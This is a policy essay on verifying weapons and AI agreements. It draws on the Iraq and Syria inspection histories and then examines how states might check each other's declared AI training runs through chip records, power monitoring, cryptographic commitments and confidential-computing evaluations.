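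Inspectors found about 22 tonnes still in storage. Iraq said the other 17 tonnes had gone to hospitals, where rioters had destroyed all of it, along with the paperwork. If so, only hospitals in regions with riots had received any. Iraq also handed over delivery documents, then admitted that it had "recreated" them.

Foreign suppliers could contradict Iraq on other points. One confirmed that Iraq had tried to order virulent strains of anthrax, which Iraq denied. Another potential supplier had information about an order of air filters for laboratories at Al Hakam, which Iraq described as an animal feed plant. In December 1994 UNSCOM asked a few governments what they knew about biological sales to Iraq. Israel supplied papers on 10 tons of growth media from Oxoid, a British company, according to a summary of a New York Times investigation by the Jewish news agency JTA.

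On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive programme and made large quantities of two biological agents at Al Hakam, but it still denied putting them into weapons. On 7 August General Hussein Kamel, who had been in charge of Iraq's banned weapons programmes for much of their history, left for Jordan. Ten days later Iraq admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads, according to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995).

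The purchase records therefore led to the first confession, and the defection led to the second. Sanctions probably mattered too. Iraq had offered to discuss biology only if it saw progress towards lifting them, and a government under less pressure might have kept blaming the rioters.

### What the inspectors missed

UNSCOM had first visited Al Hakam in September 1991, about four months after Iraq declared the site, which gave Iraq time to decontaminate, plaster and paint it. The team wrote in the summary of its inspection report that there was "absolutely no evidence" that the plant belonged to a weapons programme, but called it "highly suspicious" in its debriefing report. Its experts had also noticed that the building lacked the safety features they would expect in an anthrax plant, but these were missing because Iraq had accepted more risk to its workers.

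Inspectors took longer to learn the truth about a foot-and-mouth vaccine plant at Dora. They visited it between 1991 and 1995 and judged it legitimate, partly because its original design seemed unaltered. UNSCOM learned only after Kamel's defection that Iraq had made biological agent there. UNMOVIC thinks extensive sampling would probably have revealed this kind of past activity.

MacEachin argues that random visits would push a weapons programme out of working vaccine plants. Iraq used the Dora plant before any inspectors were in the country, so the case doesn't refute him. But it suggests that a government could risk using such a plant if it expected visitors to look around without taking samples.

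UNSCOM was also too confident about chemical weapons. In June 1995 it reported that it had a good overall picture of Iraq's past missile and chemical programmes (vLex, *'Good overall picture' provided of military weapons capabilities*). Iraq had declared only 17 months of laboratory work on the nerve agent VX. Documents UNSCOM obtained in August showed that the programme had lasted more than five years, and UNSCOM concluded that Iraq had made VX on an industrial scale.

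UNSCOM later admitted that Iraq had "very substantially misled" it for its first four years. Its favourable conclusions had generally taken Iraq's declarations at face value, according to its report in the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999* (1999). An international inspector who does that makes the government's claim of compliance more credible without verifying it.

Nuclear inspectors made a similar mistake. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) finds that the older IAEA system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Stronger rules make it easier for inspectors to follow up intelligence tips and have had no known major failures. That is encouraging, though there may be failures nobody has discovered.

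UNSCOM's monitoring seems to have worked better from 1995. By that October it covered 79 biological sites, and inspectors had made more than 150 visits in six months. Gabriele Kraatz-Wadsack, who helped to run the monitoring, argues in The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq* that it deterred Iraq from restarting banned biological work. Her evidence is that nobody has found signs of such work there between 1995 and 1998. She is judging her own work, but Coe and Vaynman's account of Iraq in 2001 also suggests that the country had no biological weapons.

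By then Iraq had the opposite problem. It could not prove that many of its weapons were gone, because it had destroyed them secretly in 1991, without international supervision. UNMOVIC calls proving a negative "mission impossible" in many cases. This can lead to false accusations, as it did when the United States reached the wrong conclusion about Iraq in 2002. The calculation above left out this danger. If an outside source catches 40 of the 100 violators but also wrongly accuses 5% of the 900 innocent countries, 45 of its 85 accusations are false. Outside evidence therefore has to be something that other people can check, like an invoice or a sample.

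### Syria's undeclared weapons

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) in 2013, after a sarin attack in Ghouta, near Damascus, killed roughly 1,400 people. Its government declared chemical weapons at 26 locations, according to the Associated Press (2026). The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversaw the removal and destruction of the declared stockpile, a job that no national regulator under President Bashar al-Assad could have done credibly.

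But the government that had used the weapons wrote the declaration. Scoop's *Syria Signals Renewed Cooperation On Chemical Weapons Destruction* recounts that from 2014 the OPCW said it could not confirm that the declaration was accurate and complete. In 2017 a chemical attack hit the town of Khan Sheikhoun.

The OPCW got much further after Assad fell in December 2024. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that inspectors, with the new government's help, found documents and dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets in May 2026. According to the transcript of a Security Council meeting, *The situation in the Middle East* (United Nations, 2026), Syria declared another production facility, two storage sites and a chemical used to make nerve agents in June, and the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in August. These were the first Syrian chemical munitions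 it had seen destroyed since 2014. The munitions awaiting destruction were empty, but the American representative said they were similar to those used at Ghouta and Khan Sheikhoun.

In October the British government said much remained to be done. The work has been dangerous, and Syria's ambassador complained that Israeli attacks had sometimes stopped it completely.

Inspection partly failed in Syria, because the OPCW could not find the hidden weapons while the government that hid them was in power. But the OPCW refused for more than ten years to call Syria's declaration complete, so other states knew that something was probably missing. They would not have learned this from a Syrian regulator's report of full compliance.

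### Which violations need outside evidence

A national regulator can reveal violations that its government would want to stop, and may also expose negligent officials if it is independent enough to publish its findings. A programme that the government itself ordered is different, even when the work is done in a civilian institute or private factory.

To detect such programmes, other states need evidence that the suspected government does not control. Defectors provided it in the Soviet case, but states cannot count on defections. Sometimes the evidence emerges only after someone has been harmed. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* accuses Russia, a CWC member, of using the nerve agent Novichok in Britain, which led to Dawn Sturgess's death in 2018.

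Inspectors looking for a state programme also have to enter military sites. Some governments have tolerated this. Susan Koch, a Pentagon official, testified in 2000 that US military facilities had received about 270 separate visits or monitoring rotations under the CWC, and that none had disclosed sensitive information as far as the Pentagon knew (U.S. House of Representatives, *The Biological Weapon Convention*, 2001). Most of these sites stored, destroyed or had once made chemical weapons, so the record is less reassuring about biodefence laboratories.

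### What export records can add

Domestic regulation is useful even against a foreign government it can't restrain, because a country that makes its exporters apply for licences and keep records also creates evidence about their buyers. Iraq could forge its own delivery notes but could not alter a seller's files in Britain. UNMOVIC found export and import papers among the best sources on Iraq's missiles. Sellers could also say what Iraq had requested but not received, which helped to show what it intended.

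A supplier's records can be useful even when the licensing decision was bad. The American Type Culture Collection, a biological supplier in Virginia, sent Iraq anthrax and other dangerous cultures with the Commerce Department's approval, according to *Iraqi Bioweapons Made in Virginia* (2003). A US inquiry, whose report RRojas Databank reproduces, later used the company's records to establish what the company had shipped. Those records went back only to 1985, so governments should probably require suppliers of the most sensitive goods to keep records for decades.

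Governments have to be willing to share what they know, and an exporter's government may be embarrassed by what its firms sold. UNSCOM had trouble getting supplier governments to confirm Iraqi purchases of chemical weapons materials (CBW Events). In April 1995 a British minister told Parliament that it was not the government's practice to comment in detail on UNSCOM's information about companies that had traded with Iraq (Hansard 1995). UNMOVIC found some governments very helpful and others uncooperative.

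A routine duty to report would depend less on goodwill. The UN later set up a system to monitor dual-use imports into Iraq, and according to a United Nations report (2006), the system gave a high degree of confidence that nobody had diverted the goods. When buyer and seller must both report a sale, inspectors can start by investigating missing or mismatched reports.

Trade records rarely establish how much a country has made. After Iraq confessed, inspectors compared its production figures with the amount of missing growth media, and the two did not match. The Christian Science Monitor's *The inspections maze* reports that UNSCOM thought Iraq could have produced several times more toxin than it declared.

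The method also works best against a country that must import what it needs. Iraq never learned to make a reliable Scud missile engine, so it had to keep buying or salvaging parts. A state that makes its own growth media leaves no foreign sales records. For AI, the closest equivalent to growth media is advanced chips. Sales records could show that a government had bought far more chips than its declared data centres could use, but they would reveal much less about a country that made its own.

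## Can one government show another that its oversight works?

If a country makes its own AI chips, a rival needs evidence from inside that country's data centres. Most of that evidence would come from the country's own companies and pass through its own regulator, so the rival needs evidence it can believe even if it distrusts both.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a rule that makes a good test case. The United States and China would each have to declare any AI training run above an agreed amount of computation before it started, and accept monitoring of it. Both could keep training, but each would have to warn the other of what it was about to build, which is a much smaller concession than accepting a limit. Daley acknowledges that even this rule might not appeal to a leading country that expected a short lead to become permanent.

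### From the company to the foreign government

Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ operations, as in the American state laws. A company with 100,000 chips in a data centre could reach it in about 29 days at the rate per chip assumed earlier. National law would make the company keep tamper-evident records of what its chips did and declare the run to its regulator. The regulator would pass the declaration to the two countries' joint technical secretariat, which would compare it with chip inventories and could ask for a visit.

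The easiest way for the company to hide a month of training would be to record it as a month of answering customers' questions. It could also split the training into smaller runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a calculation that the developers of the language model BLOOM could have disguised its training, which took 5.8 × 10²³ operations, as 58 separate runs of 10²² operations each.

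Over a year, 100,000 chips can perform about 1.26 × 10²⁷ operations, so an undeclared run at the threshold would use 8% of the company's capacity. A regulator who could account for all but 2% of the chips' work would notice the run. But a company with a million chips would need only 0.8% of its capacity for the same run, which the regulator could miss because it is within the 2% margin of error.

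| Who | What they pass on | How they could cheat | What might expose them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Chip records and declarations | Mislabel a run, divide it or use unregistered chips | Repeating samples of the work, power and network readings, employees |
| National regulator | Declarations it has checked | Overlook a favoured company or sign a false report for a state project | Records the regulator can't alter, foreign intelligence |
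| Foreign government | Questions and requests for visits | Invent suspicions to get at secrets, or hide spying functions in monitoring equipment | Joint review of requests, taking sample devices apart |

If a foreign government discovers an undeclared run, it must still determine whether the company acted alone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests using the host government's duty to report violations. The host should normally discover a violation on its own territory before foreigners do, so if it says nothing, it may be complicit. But it may also say nothing because its regulator is understaffed and missed the violation. A government that wants others to believe it is innocent therefore has a diplomatic reason to fund a good regulator.

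### What the verifier has to establish

Under the same framework, the foreign government needs confidence in four claims:

- the declared computing work happened as described;
- that work obeyed the rules;
- known data centres did no other large-scale work;
- there are no large hidden data centres or collections of chips.

A cheat will choose whichever claim is easiest to fake. If the verifier would catch 90% of violations of the first three kinds but only 20% of hidden data centres, a competent cheat will build a hidden data centre, so the system is only about 20% effective.

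Chip records address the last claim. Inspectors could follow a random sample of chips from the factory to their destruction. Timing a chip's replies to signals from several dozen computers at known locations could also show roughly where it was, because a reply can't travel faster than light. Ansari cites an estimate that setting up and running such a system would cost less than $1 million over several years. But the system depends on a secret key inside the chip, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

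Power meters and network taps help monitor known data centres. A power meter can show that chips were busy when the company said they were idle, but not what the chips were doing. Software that uses power and network readings has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, according to Ansari. But nobody has systematically tested it on operators who were trying to fool it.

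The most direct check on a declared training run is to repeat part of it. The company saves snapshots of the model during training. The verifier picks a random interval between two snapshots, reruns the training from the first with the recorded data and program, and checks whether the result is close to the second. This takes far less computation than repeating the whole run.

Random sampling can catch false records without checking every one. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) gives the chance of finding at least one false record as 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the share of records that are false and k is the number checked. If one record in a thousand is false, checking 3,200 gives a 96% chance of finding at least one, however many records there are. But sampling cannot detect missing records, and a company might forge snapshots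 that pass the test. Researchers are still working on tests to catch such forgeries.

### Checking secret work without seeing it

To repeat a training run, a verifier normally has to see the model, the data and the program, which are a developer's most valuable secrets. Confidential computing is one way to avoid exposing them. A protected part of a chip, called a secure enclave, encrypts its memory and signs a statement identifying the software it ran. A company can load its model and a verifier can load a test, and both receive only the result.

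Many leading AI chips already support confidential computing, but its security record is mixed. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of confidential computing and related security features. Software updates can't always repair a flaw in a chip, so the chip may have to be replaced. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* puts Nvidia's shipments in 2023 alone at about 4 million AI chips, and estimates that replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

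Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, propose adding a neutral data centre that both countries would build and guard. For the training rule, it would work roughly like this:

1. As the company's chips work, equipment records a cryptographic commitment, a short string that fits only the original data but doesn't reveal it.
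2. The foreign government receives the commitments and later picks some to check.
3. The company sends the original data to the neutral data centre, where computers confirm that it fits the commitments.
4. The computers repeat part of the work and test whether it followed the rules.
5. Only the verdict leaves the building.

The regulator can't later alter the company's records without detection, because the altered data would no longer match the commitments. This is the main reason to think that domestic records could convince a foreign government. The check works only if the equipment captured everything, so both sides would have to inspect the data centre and watch for extra cables or transmitters.

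For the first step, Cankaya and colleagues have designed a device that would sit on every line between a data centre and the outside world and send the foreign government only commitments. An optical splitter would let the company read everything sent to the foreign government, so neither side would have to trust a processor made by the other. The researchers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The device would make it hard to get a secretly trained model out over the monitored lines unnoticed, but it would not directly detect the training run. The design does not address hidden data centres.

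### What people can reveal

Employees and spies matter more when data centres are hidden. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists six layers of verification: chip features, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. Each layer is meant to provide meaningful evidence on its own. Harack and colleagues are less confident in the human methods and think an agreement should not rely on them alone.

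The Soviet record supports their caution. Suppose 50 people know about an illegal training run and each has a 2% chance of reporting it within a year. The chance that at least one does is 64%. But if about 1,000 of Biopreparat's experts kept its secret for 14 years before Pasechnik defected, the rate was about one defection per 14,000 person-years. At that rate, the chance that any of the 50 would report the run within a year is less than half a per cent. AI engineers may find it easier to contact foreigners than Soviet microbiologists did, but a government could restrict the travel and communications of staff on a secret project.

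Interviews let inspectors compare several people's accounts. Interviews and whistleblower programmes can start with very little preparation, and intelligence agencies already watch rival AI projects. The technical methods are much less ready. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computation today but could after about five years of serious effort. They assume, pessimistically, that developers will be able to spread training over many small sites and that algorithms will improve quickly. But they expect verification of AI in weapons to remain limited even after those five years.

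### What suits a regulator and what suits a treaty

Ansari rates 20 hardware methods by how ready they are and by how well they suit different kinds of rule. These six show the pattern:

| Method | Readiness | For a home regulator | For a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' usage and billing records | Available now | Strong fit | Limited use |
| Confidential computing that shows what software ran | Needs research | Strong fit | Useful with caveats |
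| Power monitoring | Available now for rough estimates | Useful with caveats | Strong fit |
| Visits to data centres | Available now | Useful with caveats | Strong fit |
| Tamper-resistant counters of operations on each chip | Needs research | Useful with caveats | Strong fit |
| Repeating samples of training | Needs research | Useful with caveats | Strong fit |

A domestic regulator can punish a cloud company for false billing records, but a foreign government can't, and the records are easy to forge if the company's own government helps. Ansari expects that companies that cheat will mostly alter software or disguise their work, which good versions of existing security features could largely prevent. A state that cheats might have laboratories that can open a chip and edit its circuits, or might plant a weakness in an entire production run. A chip could therefore be secure enough for a domestic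 regulator but not for one government checking another.

Ansari concludes that the methods a treaty needs most are the least mature. This is true of methods that protect secrets, but inspectors could already visit data centres, count chips and install cameras. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* similarly argues that physical access can often replace unfinished technology. For example, inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones outside. Each group could still answer customers in text, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together. Ansari is more doubtful about such limits because new training methods need much less communication between chips.

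So a treaty signed now would depend on intrusive methods, and one that protected secrets better would have to wait for the new chip features. Ansari cites estimates of 18 months to four years to develop these features and about four more years for enough data centres to adopt them. Counting from April 2026, when Ansari's paper appeared, both steps would be complete between late 2031 and 2034. The concentration of chip manufacturing makes it possible to insist on such features, but Ansari estimates that it could erode between about 2032 and 2036.

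### Two tests of confidential checking

The closest thing to a practical demonstration is a test that OpenMined, a non-profit that writes privacy software, began in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the test in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. Anthropic supplied a model, and the institute supplied test questions. A researcher wrote the test program using fake versions of both. After Anthropic and the institute had read and approved the program, it ran in a secure enclave on an Nvidia H100 chip in Microsoft's cloud. The enclave then shut down and deleted its contents.

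The process was designed to stop the institute from seeing the model's weights and Anthropic from seeing the questions. But this test involved no real secrets, because the model was GPT-2, which anyone can download, and the questions were five rows from a biology dataset. The researcher could also see the model's full design. With everyone on the same call, approving and running the test took about 28 minutes, of which computing took only 71 seconds.

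Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, wrote that people could apply this approach "at scale today". That seems premature, because the organisers had listed scale as future work and warned that large groups of chips might leak information through the timing of their communications. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* also acknowledges that the 2024 test did not achieve the main goal of protecting two organisations' actual secrets.

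A second test in 2026 did involve real secrets. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, with unpublished questions on subjects such as chemical and biological weapons. AVERI, a non-profit, ran one evaluation with questions from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, and Singapore's AI safety institute ran another with its own questions. Google could not see the questions and the evaluators could not see the model's weights, according to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026).

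The evaluators still had to trust Google a great deal. Google owned the model, provided the cloud and ran the service that confirmed what software was in the enclave. The evaluators could not inspect all of Google's code, because rewriting the model to use only public software would have taken too much work. No outsider could rebuild the enclave's operating system to check it, either. Such enclaves are secure only if the chip maker and the cloud provider do not collude against the user. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement, but a rival government probably would not.

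The 2024 test had a host that was independent of both parties, but it involved no secrets. The 2026 test did involve secrets but lacked an independent host. Chinese officials might not regard Microsoft and Nvidia as independent in any case. Neither test concerned the training rule. They showed that a verifier can question a model that its owner has chosen to submit, but not whether the owner had trained another model without disclosing it.

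The technique may be useful to national regulators sooner. NIST, the US standards institute, is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations, and American states could use something similar to test a model without taking possession of it. A regulator could also order a company to disclose its other models.

### Why better monitoring might not lead to agreement

Daley doubts that better tools will be enough, and argues that a technically better monitor can make agreement harder. Building on Coe and Vaynman's point about how much inspectors can learn, he warns that monitoring a data centre could show how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and which sites do military work. Suppose China withholds detailed power readings for this reason. The United States is then less sure that there was no secret run, so it asks for network records, which reveal even more. China becomes more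 cautious, and American opponents of the agreement use the remaining doubt to demand stricter checks.

The 1963 dispute over a nuclear test ban is an example of the politics of verification. Earthquakes and underground explosions could look alike on a seismograph, so negotiators discussed on-site inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. No expert had calculated either number, and the treaty the two countries signed that year left out underground tests. The two governments had other disagreements too, so a better seismograph might not have been enough for a complete ban.

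People who build verification tools have a good answer to part of this argument. A human inspector remembers everything interesting in a building, but Harack points out that both sides can examine a program line by line and confirm that it sends out only a verdict. Cankaya and colleagues' design would let the company check every message to the foreign government. If such tools work, a country can offer more assurance without giving up more secrets, which would weaken the cycle Daley describes.

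But a secure program can't hide what the rule requires a country to disclose. If a country must declare training runs in advance, its rival learns when they will happen, and several years of declarations would show how fast a company works. Analysts could combine them with satellite pictures, job advertisements and publications, and later AI systems might extract more from the same files. Delaying the declarations would keep the schedule secret, but the rival would lose the advance warning.

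Harack also concedes that ordinary confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models but was not designed to withstand great powers. He relies on the neutral data centre to protect state secrets, but nobody has built one. Daley wants monitoring systems to separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and to let the inspected country check what the other side collected and kept. He says it is conjecture whether this can work against a determined state. His cycle is also a prediction, since no AI agreement has yet gone through it.

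Verification must also be fast. A verifier who discovers a training run after 40 days is too late to give warning if the company finished on day 29 and copied the model. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) finds a related problem with a stricter agreement, a pause in frontier AI. As computing power grows during the pause, a secret project needs less time to reach the frontier, so the other side has less time to respond. In Gan's model, both countries can sustain the pause only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than each country gains from cooperating.

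### A trial that rival states could run

Daley recommends joint technical trials before governments commit to a treaty. The precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades testing methods that later became part of the nuclear test ban's verification system. AI would need much shorter trials, and he suggests that countries could begin with parallel or unofficial ones.

For the training rule, the United States and China could each set aside eight groups of chips in a civilian data centre and use a much lower threshold. Over ten weeks, this would give 80 separate weeks of work in each country. The host would secretly choose 40 of them for undeclared training runs and record its choices in a cryptographic commitment so that it couldn't change them later. The company would hide 20 of these runs from its regulator, and the regulator would help to hide the other 20. The visiting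 country would have to identify each week that contained a run before that run finished.

The 20 weeks with a dishonest regulator matter most. If the visitors caught 18 of 20 runs when only the company lied but 4 of 20 when the regulator lied too, the system would depend on the regulator's honesty. Even with so few runs, the uncertainty ranges (roughly 70% to 97% and 8% to 42%) would not overlap. If the visitors caught about 18 in both cases and made few false accusations in the 40 innocent weeks, the evidence would be reliable enough even if the government lied, and domestic records would be far more useful to a rival than a regulator's signature.

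The trial should also test secrecy. Each host could plant invented secrets, such as a false training method, and the visitors would try to extract them through the monitoring equipment. If they succeeded often, Daley's pessimism would look justified. Governments would have a reason to cheat, because an intelligence agency that found a leak might keep quiet and save it for later. It might also hold back its best methods of hiding a run. Offering independent teams large rewards for finding weaknesses would reduce this problem, but both governments should treat a good result as the best the system is likely to do.

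The two governments could test random location checks by moving some registered chips without notice and seeing whether the checks reveal that they are missing. If 200 of 10,000 chips were missing, checking 200 at random would have about a 98% chance of discovering at least one missing chip. The test could not show that a country has no secret data centre, because chips that never entered the register would not be in the sample. Finding those chips would still depend on factory records, intelligence and people willing to talk.
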